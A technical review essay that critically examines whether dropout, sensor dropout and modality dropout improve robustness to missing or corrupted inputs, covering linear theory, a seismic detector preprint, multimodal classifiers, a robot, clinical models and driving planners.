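The proof requires the output to be a weighted sum of the inputs, which it isn't in a neural network. For example, a single unit with the S-shaped activation 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and squared loss can have a lower average loss with dropout than without it. If the feature is 1, the weight is −4 and the correct label is 1, the output is 0.018 and the loss is 0.964. Dropout at q = 0.5 changes s to either 0 or −8, so the loss becomes 0.25 or 0.999, which averages 0.625. The average loss is lower because deleting the input moves the output from near 0, the wrong label, to 0.5.

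Blanchet and colleagues prove that if dropout is the worst noise for every number of features, every set of weights and every data distribution, then the loss must be a convex function of the weighted sum. Among models that apply the squared loss to some transformation of the sum, only linear regression meets this condition.

The theorem also applies to the last hidden layer, because the output layer often has the form of a generalised linear model whose features are that layer's activations. Dropout is then the worst independent multiplicative noise on those activations. The paper reports that no general results were found for noise on the inputs, but it offers a heuristic argument for one case, where the output layer is an ordinary linear regression and the input noise is almost always small. Each hidden unit's response to the noise is then roughly linear, and dropout is again the worst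 choice. The paper notes that this argument fits only drop rates very close to zero, far below the 0.2 that practitioners often use for inputs.

The last-layer result applies to a real shift only if the shift changes the activations in roughly the way the theorem allows. Fog in a photograph probably doesn't, because it changes many activations together and in a consistent direction. This violates both the independence condition and the requirement that the multipliers average 1.

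The theorem is also about the exact minimum of the dropout loss, whereas engineers approach that minimum through many small steps with random masks. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) points out that there is little theory about those steps, even for linear models.

Some newer papers do analyze networks, but they don't consider shifted data. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) derive equations for how a two-layer network changes during training with dropout. They find that dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units and limits the effect of wrong labels, and that the best drop rate rises with the noise in the data. These are reasons dropout might help even without a shift. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) is about when training could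 break down because the dropout masks leave no path from a deep network's input to its output.

*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) is closer to robustness, since it claims a bound on how much the output changes when a dropout-trained network loses a unit, but it gives only a sketch of a proof. It also puts the critical failure level at about 15 to 20 per cent of a layer's units for q = 0.5, arguing that smaller losses stay within the range of masks used in training. That argument doesn't establish the threshold, though the threshold might be right in practice. Training at q = 0.5 removes about half the units each time, and in a layer of 100 units, fewer than one mask in a billion removes 20 or fewer.

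### Altitude training

Dropout can also lower the error on uncorrupted test data. *Altitude Training* (Wager, Fithian and colleagues, 2014) explains how this might happen when a linear classifier sorts documents by their words. Dropout deletes words from the training documents, which makes them harder to classify than the complete documents in the test set. The paper compares this to a marathon runner who trains at high altitude and then races at sea level.

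The proof assumes a Poisson topic model. Each document has a label, which determines the probability of each topic. Given the topic, the word counts are independent and Poisson-distributed. Dropout here deletes each occurrence of a word with probability q and does not rescale the remaining counts, so a word that appears four times might appear twice after dropout.

Suppose the correct answer for some topic is "positive", and the classifier outputs it when its weighted sum is above zero. In a long document, the sum has many small independent terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Dropout multiplies the mean by 1 − q, and the variance by the same factor, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The distance from the mean to zero, measured in standard deviations, therefore shrinks from μ/σ to √(1 − q) × μ/σ.

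In the paper's example, μ = 2.5, σ = 1 and q = 0.5. The distance is 2.5 standard deviations for complete documents, which gives an error rate of 0.6 per cent, and 1.77 for half documents, which gives 3.9 per cent. A classifier that does tolerably on half documents does very well on complete ones. The error on complete documents is roughly the error on thinned documents raised to the power 1/(1 − q). This approximation is crude. Here the exponent is 2, and squaring 3.9 per cent gives 0.15 per cent, about a quarter of the true figure. The formal theorem allows for this with constants and logarithmic factors.

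The theorem bounds the excess error, meaning how much worse the trained classifier is than the best one it could have learned from unlimited data. For ordinary training with d different words and n documents, a standard bound is about √(d/n). With dropout at q = 0.5, it becomes about

d/n + 1/√λ,

where λ is the average length of a document. Ignoring constants, if d/n is 0.01 and documents average 10,000 words, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.02. If they average 20 words, the second term alone is 0.22 and the advantage is gone. The result also requires the evidence to be spread over many words, and the topics to be reasonably common and distinct. Wager and colleagues say outright that dropout can't be expected to do well if a few features carry all the signal.

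Dropout also introduces a bias, because the best linear classifier for short documents is generally not the best one for long documents. With enough data, this bias outweighs the reduction in excess error, and ordinary training does better. This happened in a simulation with a vocabulary of 500 words, 14 of them informative. A drop rate of 0.95, which cut documents from about 1,000 words to 50, was nearly the best choice for training sets of moderate size, and less dropout was better for large ones. Real film reviews gave a similar pattern. With 1,200 training reviews and about 51,000 features, classifiers with higher drop rates learned faster at first and then levelled off. On a larger set of 25,000 reviews, the advantage of dropout also shrank with more data, but the set was too small for ordinary training to match it.

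None of these tests involves a shift, since the training and test reviews come from the same source. The mechanism even relies on intact test documents. If they also lost half their words, the error rate of the classifier in the example would return to 3.9 per cent.

When dropout improves accuracy on shifted data, the cause may not be greater robustness to the shift. Suppose training with dropout on film reviews reduces a classifier's errors on reviews of kitchen equipment. Dropout may have helped the classifier cope with the change of subject, or it may have helped it learn more from the same number of film reviews. Telling these apart requires at least measuring the change in error on new film reviews too. If that error fell by the same amount, there would be little reason to credit robustness.

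## Sensor dropout in detectors of earthquakes and machine vibration

Kurosawa's preprint of June 2026 tests directly whether training with missing inputs helps against a different kind of damage. He tested detectors on dead sensors and on added noise, which none of them had met in training. On clean test data, his main network has an AUC of 1.000 whether or not it trained with sensor dropout. A gain under noise therefore can't just be a carry-over from better ordinary accuracy, as it could be with film reviews. (Scores this close to perfect might still hide a difference in how widely the two networks separate events from background.)

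The main practical use is monitoring small earthquakes caused by geothermal plants or underground carbon dioxide storage. Sensors at such sites fail regularly, and the small earthquakes that make up most of the catalogue are the easiest to miss in noise.

### Three sources, eight channels

Kurosawa combined three public sets of recordings. The first comes from Hi-net, a network of seismometers in Japan. The second comes from Utah FORGE, a geothermal research site where engineers ran an optical fibre down a borehole. Laser light scattered back along the fibre shows tiny changes in its length, so each stretch of fibre works as a separate sensor. The third, MAFAULDA, contains recordings of a rotating machine on a test rig. In MAFAULDA, an "event" means that the machine has a fault.

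He converted all the data into windows of eight channels with 256 samples each, so that one detector could handle all three sources. The channels are more interchangeable in some sources than in others. Neighbouring stretches of fibre record nearly the same wave, whereas MAFAULDA's channels are six vibration signals, a tachometer that measures rotation speed, and a microphone (Lo, Rossi and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Class Electrical and Mechanical Fault Classification Using Random Convolutional Kernels*).

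MAFAULDA has 1,951 recordings of five seconds each, but according to *Machine Fault Classification using Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023), only 49 of them show the machine running normally. Kurosawa's count of 19,136 industrial windows is exactly what one gets by cutting 80 windows from each normal recording and 8 from each faulty one:

49 × 80 + 1,902 × 8 = 19,136.

If he did this, his test set can contain at most seven normal recordings. Hundreds of windows from seven runs of a machine are much weaker evidence about false alarms than hundreds of separate runs would be. Windows from the same recording are very alike, so Lo and colleagues took only three from each. They also never split a recording between training and test data.

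### CEPHALON and three simpler networks

CEPHALON has eight parallel branches called arms and three parallel components called hearts, the same numbers as an octopus. Kurosawa trained it to work with any subset of these arms and hearts.

He compared it with three simpler networks. The first, a simple convolutional network, slides short filters along the recording. The second, a temporal convolutional network, also slides filters but leaves gaps between the samples each one reads, so it can cover a longer stretch of time. The third, a small Transformer, compares different parts of the window with each other.

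Kurosawa trained all four networks with sensor dropout at q = 0.2. He also trained an otherwise identical version of CEPHALON without it. His tables include no such versions of the simpler networks, which matters for both of his main conclusions.

### Dead sensors

To simulate sensor failure, Kurosawa zeroed randomly chosen sets of four or seven channels in the test windows. The AUCs were as follows.

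| Network | Sensor dropout in training | No dead channels | 4 dead | 7 dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | no | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| CEPHALON | yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Simple convolutional | yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional | yes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Small Transformer | yes | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

Sensor dropout turns a poor detector into a very good one when four channels are dead, without measurably reducing performance on clean data. It hardly helps CEPHALON when seven are dead.

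An obvious explanation is that such severe damage is rare in training. At least four channels were missing in 5.6 per cent of CEPHALON's training windows, but the probability of losing exactly seven of the eight channels is 8 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8, or about 1 in 12,000. A pass through all 19,136 industrial windows would therefore include only one or two such cases.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. The two convolutional networks were trained with the same sensor dropout and still reach about 0.75 with seven channels dead, so a single channel must contain useful information that CEPHALON misses. Kurosawa advises caution about this condition, which he calls near-degenerate for every model.

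He concludes that robustness to dead sensors comes from the training and that any of the networks can gain it. The comparison of CEPHALON trained with and without sensor dropout supports this well. For the simpler networks, the table shows only that they are robust after training with sensor dropout, and they might have been fairly robust without it.

The scores of the CEPHALON trained without sensor dropout also suggest what is wrong with it. Imagine a detector that reads only one channel. While that channel works, it gives every event a score of 1 and every non-event a score of 0, and when the channel is dead it always answers 0. If the channel works with probability p, the AUC is

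p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + p/2,

because events with a working channel outrank all non-events and the other events tie with them. With four of eight channels dead, p is 1/2 and the AUC is 0.75. With seven dead, p is 1/8 and the AUC is 0.563. The measured values are 0.741 and 0.543. Two numbers can't prove that the network relied on a single channel, and a less extreme kind of dependence could produce similar ones. Kurosawa's plot of how much each channel matters does, however, show this network leaning on individual channels, unlike the one trained with sensor dropout.

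### Noise that was absent from training

For the unmatched test, Kurosawa left all sensors working and added white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. A dash means his tables give no value.

| Network | Sensor dropout in training | 0 dB | −2.5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | no | 0.808 | – | 0.603 | – |
| CEPHALON | yes | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.738 |
| CEPHALON, one arm and one heart at test time | yes | about 0.96 | – | 0.853 | – |
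| Simple convolutional | yes | about 0.93 | 0.572 | 0.512 | about 0.50 |
| Temporal convolutional | yes | about 0.82 | 0.532 | 0.502 | about 0.50 |
| Small Transformer | yes | about 0.89 | 0.805 | 0.698 | about 0.53 |

At −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the signal, sensor dropout raises CEPHALON's AUC from 0.603 to 0.899. This is the best evidence in the preprint that simulating one kind of damage during training can also help with other kinds. Without sensor dropout, CEPHALON has an AUC of 0.808 at 0 dB; with it, the AUC falls to that level only at roughly −8 dB, based on linear interpolation between the values at −5 and −10 dB. The network trained with sensor dropout therefore tolerates about six times as much noise power for the same AUC.

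Kurosawa attributes the gain to redundant features, which should make noise in some channels less likely to dominate the answer. But the noise in these tests apparently affects all eight channels, so the network has no clean ones to rely on. The gain would then have to come from averaging out independent noise, as in the linear classifiers.

The 8 dB gain fits this account well. Averaging eight equally good channels improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 8, or 9 dB, over a single channel. If the network without sensor dropout depended on about one channel, averaging could provide a gain close to this size.

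The two convolutional networks don't fit Kurosawa's reasoning. They cope well with half their channels dead, so they can't be relying on a single channel either, and by that reasoning they should also resist noise. Yet at −2.5 dB they are not far above guessing. Sensor dropout, and the use of several channels that it encourages, is evidently not enough to make a network resist noise. The small Transformer is in between, at 0.805.

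Kurosawa acknowledges this and suggests that sensor dropout interacts with CEPHALON's more expressive trunk (the main body of the network), but he doesn't identify which part of the trunk is responsible.

One possible explanation is that CEPHALON's training included internal failures as well as sensor failures, because it learned to work with any subset of its arms and hearts. The simpler networks have no arms or hearts, so they were trained with sensor dropout alone. The CEPHALON without sensor dropout was presumably trained with internal failures alone, since everything else about it was the same. At −5 dB, the networks trained with only one kind of damage score between 0.50 and 0.70, and the only network trained with both scores 0.899. But CEPHALON also differs from the simpler networks in many other ways, including its size, so this comparison can't establish that the combination explains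 its higher score.

Kurosawa tested whether the redundant arms and hearts explain how CEPHALON handles noise by running the trained network with one arm and one heart. The AUC at −5 dB fell only from 0.899 to 0.853, and he concludes that redundancy is a secondary cause. That holds for the trained network, which doesn't need many arms at once to handle noise. But the remaining arm had trained alongside seven others that repeatedly dropped out, which may have affected what it learned. Testing this would require training one CEPHALON with a single arm and heart from the start, and another with all its parts always present.

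His practical advice, that a simple, lightweight detector trained with sensor dropout can provide a meaningful share of the robustness to noise, goes further than his results support. The simple convolutional network was trained this way, yet it performs close to guessing at −5 dB. Sensor dropout may have contributed to its score of 0.93 at 0 dB, but we can't tell without comparing it to a version trained without sensor dropout.

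### Loud windows stay loud

Another problem is that Kurosawa scales the noise to each window's power, so a test at −10 dB adds noise with ten times the window's original power, whether or not the window contains an event.

Suppose an earthquake window has a power of 9 and a background window has a power of 1. At −10 dB, the added noise has a power of 90 in the earthquake window and 10 in the background window. The totals are 99 and 11, so the earthquake window is still nine times as powerful. A detector that measured only loudness would rank the two correctly at any noise level.

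At a real site, noise from a nearby pump doesn't become quieter when there is no earthquake. If the pump added noise with a power of 90 to both windows, the totals would be 99 and 91, and the difference in loudness would be much harder to detect.

In his quality checks of the fibre recordings, Kurosawa found that windows with and without events differ mainly in amplitude, and he chose a normalisation that preserves it. CEPHALON's results on these recordings look much as they would if it were ranking windows by amplitude. Its AUC is 0.893 at −5 dB and 0.907 at −10 dB, although the noise power more than triples. The small rise is within sampling error, because the test set has only 150 fibre windows and the standard error is about 0.026 if half of them contain events. But there is no sign of a decline, while the overall AUC drops from 0.899 to 0.738.

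This is an inference from how the noise is scaled, and Kurosawa didn't test it. It also depends on the order of steps in his program, because the difference would disappear if the program divided every window by its own loudness after adding the noise.

Loudness also doesn't immediately explain why the convolutional networks perform at chance on the same fibre windows, where the cue should be just as available. One possible explanation is that their scores reach a ceiling. In the example, the noisy background window has a power of 11, more than the 9 of a clean earthquake window. A network that had learned to classify anything above 5 as an event might give both noisy windows a score of practically 1, and tied scores produce an AUC of 0.5. The networks would then differ mainly in how their scores behave on unusually loud inputs, rather than in how well they distinguish earthquakes from noise.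 Sensor dropout might improve this behaviour because it varies the total loudness during training, although it only makes windows quieter.

Adding noise of the same absolute power to every window would be an easy way to check this. A detector that measures only total power would also be a useful baseline. Kurosawa has released his code and all the recordings are public, so neither test requires new data.

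He repeated the experiment with pink noise, which has more of its power at low frequencies and is closer to what sensors record in the field. CEPHALON kept its advantage, most clearly below −5 dB. This makes the choice of white noise less of a concern, but loud windows remain loud whatever the noise's spectrum.

Pink noise also doesn't imitate disturbances that reach many sensors at once, such as wind or traffic. The program probably draws the noise separately for each channel, which would make averaging as effective as it can be. Averaging eight channels reduces independent noise by 9 dB, but only by 2.5 dB if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between channels. Kurosawa considers a test with noise recorded on a real fibre the most important next step.

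### One training run and one overall score

The noise results are averages over three random draws of noise, but Kurosawa seems to have trained only one network for each condition, so his error bars show how much the score varies with the noise but not with the training run. Two networks with the same design and data can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs because of their random starting weights. The simple convolutional network's score falls from 0.93 to 0.572 between 0 and −2.5 dB, and with such a steep drop, a second training run might fail at a noticeably different noise level. The difference of 0.30 that sensor dropout makes at −5 dB is large enough that it may well survive repetition, but one pair of networks can't show how typical it is.

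The overall AUC is also hard to interpret if it pools the windows from all three sources, as its name suggests. It then includes comparisons between an event from one source and a non-event from another, and a detector can do well on those just by recognising the source. About 80 per cent of the industrial test windows are events. If 100 such windows were combined with 100 from a source where only half are events, a detector that couldn't recognise events but always gave industrial windows the higher score would have an AUC of 0.66. This is higher than CEPHALON's 0.603 without sensor dropout, so a score in that range might not reflect any ability to detect events. This effect wouldn't account for 0.899, but AUCs for each source would be easier to trust.

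The nearly perfect scores on clean industrial data are also a little surprising. Lo and colleagues used windows of similar length, 250 samples. At MAFAULDA's original sampling rate, these last 5 milliseconds, less than a third of a turn of the shaft even at top speed. When they plotted the features their method extracted from these windows, the healthy machine overlapped with several kinds of fault. Kurosawa's detectors had an easier task, since they only had to distinguish faulty from normal, and he may have resampled the recordings so that each window covers more time. But with about seven normal recordings in the test set, detectors could also do well by picking up on incidental details of how those recordings were made.

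No reviewed version of the preprint or independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026.

### A source left out of training

Kurosawa also tried a larger shift, training the detector on two of the sources and testing it on the third. When the fibre recordings were left out of training, the detector's AUC on them was 0.241. If half of the 150 test windows are events, this is more than five standard errors below 0.5, although he describes it as chance level. The detector usually scored fibre windows with events lower than those without, and reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.759.

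Some feature that indicated an event in the seismic and industrial data must therefore have indicated background in the fibre data, like a spurious feature whose correlation reverses. Sensor dropout doesn't protect against this if the misleading feature is present in all eight channels. There is no result here for a detector trained without sensor dropout, so it is unclear whether sensor dropout made the reversal better or worse.

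A few labelled examples recover most of the lost performance. Adding five fibre windows per class to the training data from the other two sources raises the AUC to 0.93, compared with 0.89 for a detector trained on those windows alone. With about 50 windows per class, both approaches reach 0.974, so the other sources no longer help.

### Fault training in forecasting

The closest independent evidence comes from networks that forecast sensor readings. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) test forecasters on data from air pollution, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and traffic on Californian freeways. They corrupt the recent readings given to the forecaster, but not the future values it has to predict, and measure how much the error grows. The eight faults include added noise, drift, stuck sensors and gaps in the data.

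One of the methods they compare, fault augmentation, trains on simulated faults. They use seven kinds of fault that are related to the test faults but not the same, so that the model isn't trained on the faults used to test it. These cover more than missing channels, so the method is broader than sensor dropout, and the experiment doesn't replicate Kurosawa's.

Fault augmentation did better than the other methods on the traffic data, where stuck sensors and missing readings did the most harm. Where noise, drift and other wrong values did the most harm, two other methods did best: training on inputs altered to increase the error as much as possible, and training on inputs with random perturbations. This pattern fits the view that simulated faults help most against similar faults, but it is only a ranking, and a method that ranks third against noise can still be much better than no method at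 all.

The noise in this benchmark is milder than Kurosawa's. Its standard deviation is at most that of the sensor's readings in the training data (0 dB), and it affects at most half of the eligible channels. But Windmann and colleagues set the noise level from the training data rather than from each window, so a quiet window can receive as much noise as a loud one. Setting the noise level this way in Kurosawa's test would remove the loudness cue.

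## Dropping whole inputs in robots, vehicles and clinical models

Kurosawa's eight channels all carry much the same kind of signal, but a robot may receive camera images, a written instruction and motor readings, and a clinical model may receive scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Each of these inputs carries different information, so the others can only partly replace one that is missing. Modality dropout prepares a network for missing inputs by removing whole types of input at random during training. Engineers also use it to stop a network from relying almost entirely on its most informative input.

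### The procedure

Each type of input first passes through an encoder, a part of the network that turns it into a list of numbers. Modality dropout works on these lists before the network combines them.

1. Choose which inputs to drop. In the simplest version, each input has the same drop rate q, independently of the others. If the draw removes everything, put one input back.
2. Replace the numbers from each dropped input with a placeholder. This can be all zeros, another fixed value such as −1, or a list of numbers that the network learns during training.
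3. Leave the other inputs as they are, without rescaling them, for the same reason as Kurosawa.

The drop rate can stay fixed, follow a schedule, or depend on how much the network currently relies on each input.

### When one input dominates

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, measured this reliance in classifiers that take a picture and a text. They trained one version of each classifier on both inputs and another on text alone, then tested both without the picture. The version trained on both inputs did worse in all 27 combinations of architecture and dataset.

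The largest loss was on SNLI-VE, where the classifier decides whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of "yes" answers that are right and the percentage of true "yes" cases that the classifier finds. One classifier scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the picture, while its counterpart trained only on text scored 81.9. The missing information therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 20.3 points lost, and training on both inputs accounts for the other 15.5. Averaged over all 27 combinations, the loss is 4.7 points, of which about 3.3 come from training on both inputs.

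A simple explanation is that the classifier was never trained on blank pictures, whereas its text-only counterpart was trained only on them. Sui and colleagues offer a more specific, geometric explanation. A layer's weights respond strongly to some directions in its input and hardly at all to others. They measured the angle between the strongest directions in the two versions of each classifier. Larger angles in the layers that combine text and picture were associated with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 after rescaling the figures within each family of architectures.

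They then rotated the directions in one layer three quarters of the way towards the text-only version. In the worst case above, this raised the score without the picture from 66.4 to 74.4 and lowered the score with the picture by 0.1 points. Since nothing else changed, that layer must cause some of the loss. But the same edit barely helped BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model.

This edit isn't dropout. The paper's closest method to dropout is Dual CE, a comparison method that trains on every example both with and without the picture and gives the loss without the picture a weight of 0.5. (If the other loss has a weight of 1, this is on average the same as dropping the picture with q = 1/3.) The F1 scores on SNLI-VE were as follows.

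| Architecture | Ordinary, with picture | Dual CE, with picture | Ordinary, no picture | Dual CE, no picture | Text-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention fusion | 86.6 | 85.7 | 66.4 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| CLIP with mean pooling | 76.6 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 77.5 |

Dropping the picture during training recovers 64 to 91 per cent of the performance lost by training on both inputs, but lowers performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points when both inputs are present. It never beats the text-only version, so an engineer with room for two networks could do slightly better by switching to the text-only one whenever the picture is missing. The comparison tests only a matched shift, with inputs either complete or missing the picture. It doesn't cover blurred pictures or pictures of the wrong scene.

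The score of 81.9 is odd because a sentence alone shouldn't reveal whether an unseen picture supports it. Sui and colleagues acknowledge concerns that SNLI-VE sentences contain accidental clues, and report that the losses also appear on datasets without such clues. On SNLI-VE, though, dropping the picture may partly train the network to use those clues. Higher accuracy with an input missing doesn't necessarily mean that the network has learned anything reliable, as with the spurious features in the linear classifier.

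### A robot that loses its cameras

Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested modality dropout on a real two-armed robot performing six tasks, such as standing a bottle upright, closing a zipper and pulling out a plug. They trained the network on 100 human demonstrations per task. Its inputs are images from three cameras, a written instruction and the motor currents, which reflect contact with objects. It outputs commands in short series called chunks.

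The method drops whichever type of input currently receives the most attention. The network combines its inputs using attention weights, which determine how much each piece of input contributes to a weighted average. At every training step, the program calculates each input type's share of the total weight. In the next step, it drops the type with the largest share from each example with probability q. The drop rate q starts at 0, rises to 0.6 by step 60,000, and falls from step 240,000 until it is 0 again at step 300,000, so training ends with complete inputs. The loss also includes a small term that favors evenly divided attention.

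The control version picked the target at random and left out the reward. The vision-loss test blanked all three cameras at once for a random 10 per cent of chunks.

| Training | Successes, cameras working | Successes, cameras cutting out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is much too large to be due to chance. The robot's commands were also steadier after targeted dropout. When a chunk generated without images arrived, the commands jumped by 2.3 times the usual amount, compared with 3.1 times after ordinary training.

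With working cameras, targeted dropout didn't reduce total successes, but the results differed between tasks. The robot trained with targeted dropout failed to grasp the zipper's tab in all five trials, whereas the ordinary version closed the zipper in three. The targeted version stood the bottle up in all five trials, compared with two for the ordinary version. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may harm precise grasping, but five trials per task are too few to tell. The targeted version even succeeded at unplugging more often with the cameras cutting out (five trials) than with them working (three), presumably by chance.

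Dropout may not account for all of the improvement. Before it began, the reward for even attention had already brought the attention shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motors, and they were the same at the end of training. With random dropout and no reward, vision's final share was 0.95. The paper doesn't include a version with the reward but no dropout, which would show what dropout adds. The targeted version also trained without its cameras more often, in about 31 per cent of examples at the peak drop rate, compared with 20 per cent for the random version.

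The poor result for random dropout is surprising because fixed-rate random dropout does no such harm in the truck and clinical studies below. Each version of the robot's network seems to have been trained only once, so one bad run could explain the result.

Shikada and colleagues blanked images with the same operation in testing as in training, so the test shift matched the simulated dropout. They didn't test a camera that stays off or an object that hides part of the view.

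### Truck engines with nothing missing

*When More Modalities Hurt* (Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2026) used modality dropout to train a model to identify which of five engine components was faulty in 885 truck repair cases. The inputs are the technician's written complaint, a summary of sensor readings, and the fault codes stored by the truck's computers. The researchers zeroed each input with probability q = 0.2 for a whole batch at a time, and restored the text if every input had been zeroed. When text and codes are the only inputs, the model trains on both in 64 per cent of batches, on text alone in 20 per cent and on codes alone in 16 per cent.

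The best result, 68.8 per cent accuracy using text and codes with dropout, is 3.5 points above text alone. But adding the codes without dropout gave 67.9 per cent, so dropout contributed only 0.9 points, or about eight of the 885 cases. With all three inputs, dropout raised accuracy from 67.2 to 67.9 per cent. Even the 3.5-point difference isn't statistically significant over the five rounds of cross-validation (p = 0.21).

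The paper also reports that fusion with dropout raises accuracy on fuel-system faults from 15 to 38 per cent. Elsewhere it gives 37 per cent for text and codes, apparently without dropout. There are only 60 fuel-system cases, so the two results differ by about one truck.

Zafar and colleagues say that their network naturally handles a missing input because it has trained on every combination. This is plausible, but they report only tests with all inputs active, so they measure neither the benefit when an input is missing nor the effect of an unmatched shift. They do show that modality dropout at this rate caused no visible loss of accuracy on complete inputs.

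### Drop rates that follow usefulness

In *ShapKO*, Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026) also drop the dominant input more often, but they measure dominance by accuracy rather than attention. One of their tasks is to detect prostate cancer from three kinds of magnetic resonance image: T2-weighted images, diffusion-weighted images, and ADC maps, which the scanner's software calculates from the diffusion-weighted images.

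At regular intervals during training, the program tests the network on every combination of inputs. It then gives each input a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a team's result among its members. For instance, the Shapley value of the diffusion images is a weighted average of how much adding them to each combination of the other inputs raises the AUC.

To turn these values into drop rates, the program subtracts the smallest value from all three and divides by the new total, which gives shares w that add up to 1. Each drop rate is then

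q = 0.206 × √(3w),

within fixed limits. The constant 0.206 is the rate at which half of all examples would keep all three inputs. Starting from the AUCs of the ordinary network, and counting a network without any inputs as 0.5, the formula gives about 0.28 for diffusion images and 0.22 for ADC maps. The weakest input always has a share of zero, so the T2-weighted images get the lower limit, 0.02.

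The AUCs are averages over five rounds of cross-validation.

| Inputs at test time | Ordinary training | Fixed drop rate | ShapKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| T2-weighted and diffusion | 0.777 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| Diffusion only | 0.773 | 0.818 | 0.842 |
| T2-weighted only | 0.656 | 0.685 | 0.663 |

ShapKO improves the AUC by 0.056 with complete inputs, but only by 0.039 on average over the six incomplete combinations. It seems to make the detector better in general, with little sign of extra tolerance for missing images. The fixed rate gives smaller gains, 0.009 with complete inputs and 0.026 on average with incomplete ones, but this pattern better fits the idea that dropping inputs during training helps the network cope with missing ones. These comparisons are rough, because the ordinary network's AUC on diffusion images alone had a standard deviation of 0.157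 between rounds.

Nizam and colleagues also tested survival prediction in cancer patients and six kinds of prediction from hospital records. They again found that dropping inputs during training did not reduce performance when all inputs were available. The gains were modest for survival prediction, and those for hospital records were clearest when only one input remained. All these tests remove inputs in the same way as the training, so they don't measure how well the models handle noisy scans or patients from a different hospital.

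### Hiding a car's past from itself

Dropout can also hide an input that will always be available but that the network misuses. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used about 60 days of driving to train a network to imitate human drivers. The network receives a top-down map of the scene, including other vehicles, traffic lights and a trail of dots marking the car's own recent positions. It outputs the path the car should follow next.

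The trail of past motion lets a network predict most stops without using the stop sign. Human drivers slow down before they reach the sign, so the network can predict the stop by continuing a deceleration that has already begun. This works on recorded drives because the human driver always starts braking in time. When the network drives, the trail shows its own past motion. If the network brakes only when the trail already shows a deceleration, it never starts braking and the car runs the stop sign.

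*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and illustrates it with a car at a red light. Suppose the recording has 20 seconds of waiting and then 10 seconds of driving, with ten decisions per second. A network that always repeats the previous action gets 299 of the 300 decisions right, but it would wait at the light forever. In six simulated control tasks, the paper found that imitating networks' actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the expert's were, and some simulated runners never started moving.

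Bansal and colleagues therefore deleted the trail, apart from the car's current position, in half of the training examples. To see how this can help, suppose a linear classifier is trained on recordings in which the past motion always agrees with the correct action, while the scene agrees with it only 90 per cent of the time. Minimising squared loss gives the past motion a weight of 1 and the scene a weight of 0. Hiding the past motion half the time during training, without rescaling, changes the weights to 0.53 and 0.59, so the classifier follows the scene when the two disagree. In this example, that requires a drop rate above 0.45.

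As discussed earlier, dropping every feature at the same rate made a linear classifier rely more on spurious features. Here, the designer already suspects one input and drops only that one.

The ablation in *ChauffeurNet* doesn't measure how much hiding the trail helped, because all five versions of the network were trained that way. The first otherwise uses only plain imitation. The others add artificially disturbed trajectories, penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and two ways of reducing the influence of imitation. All five stopped correctly at stop signs and red lights. When they started off-centre on a curve, the first version never recovered and the final version always did. The final version hit a parked car in 10 per cent of trials, compared with about half for the others. It also behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes with and without stop signs, which suggests that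 it had learned to respond to the signs.

The first version predicted recorded human driving more accurately than the final one but drove far worse, so an engineer who checked only the recordings would have picked the wrong network.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a more useful ablation in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. They applied dropout to the car's current speed, acceleration and steering, but never to its position or heading. The network drives the car in the simulations, and all scores run from 0 to 100.

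| Information about the car itself | Dropout | Recorded drives | Simulation, replayed traffic | Simulation, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes past motion | no | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 |
| Position and heading only | no | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Also speed, acceleration and steering | no | 88.6 | 83.2 | 74.8 |
| Also speed, acceleration and steering | yes | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 |

Dropout improves both simulation scores and slightly lowers the score on recorded drives, as expected if it discourages a shortcut. All inputs are present in the simulations, and the distribution shift comes from the network's own driving, which dropout doesn't imitate. This is the best evidence in this section that dropping inputs can help with something other than missing inputs.

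The size of the gain is less certain. The paper gives two scores in reacting traffic for what appears to be the same network without dropout, 77.5 and 74.8, so the improvement there is either 3.1 or 5.8 points. Never providing speed, acceleration and steering works almost as well as dropout in these simulations. On a harder set of scenes, dropout scores higher than leaving those inputs out in replayed traffic (72.7 to 68.4) but lower in reacting traffic (61.7 to 63.1). Cheng and colleagues also didn't try dropout on the past motion itself, so neither paper directly tests the original remedy.

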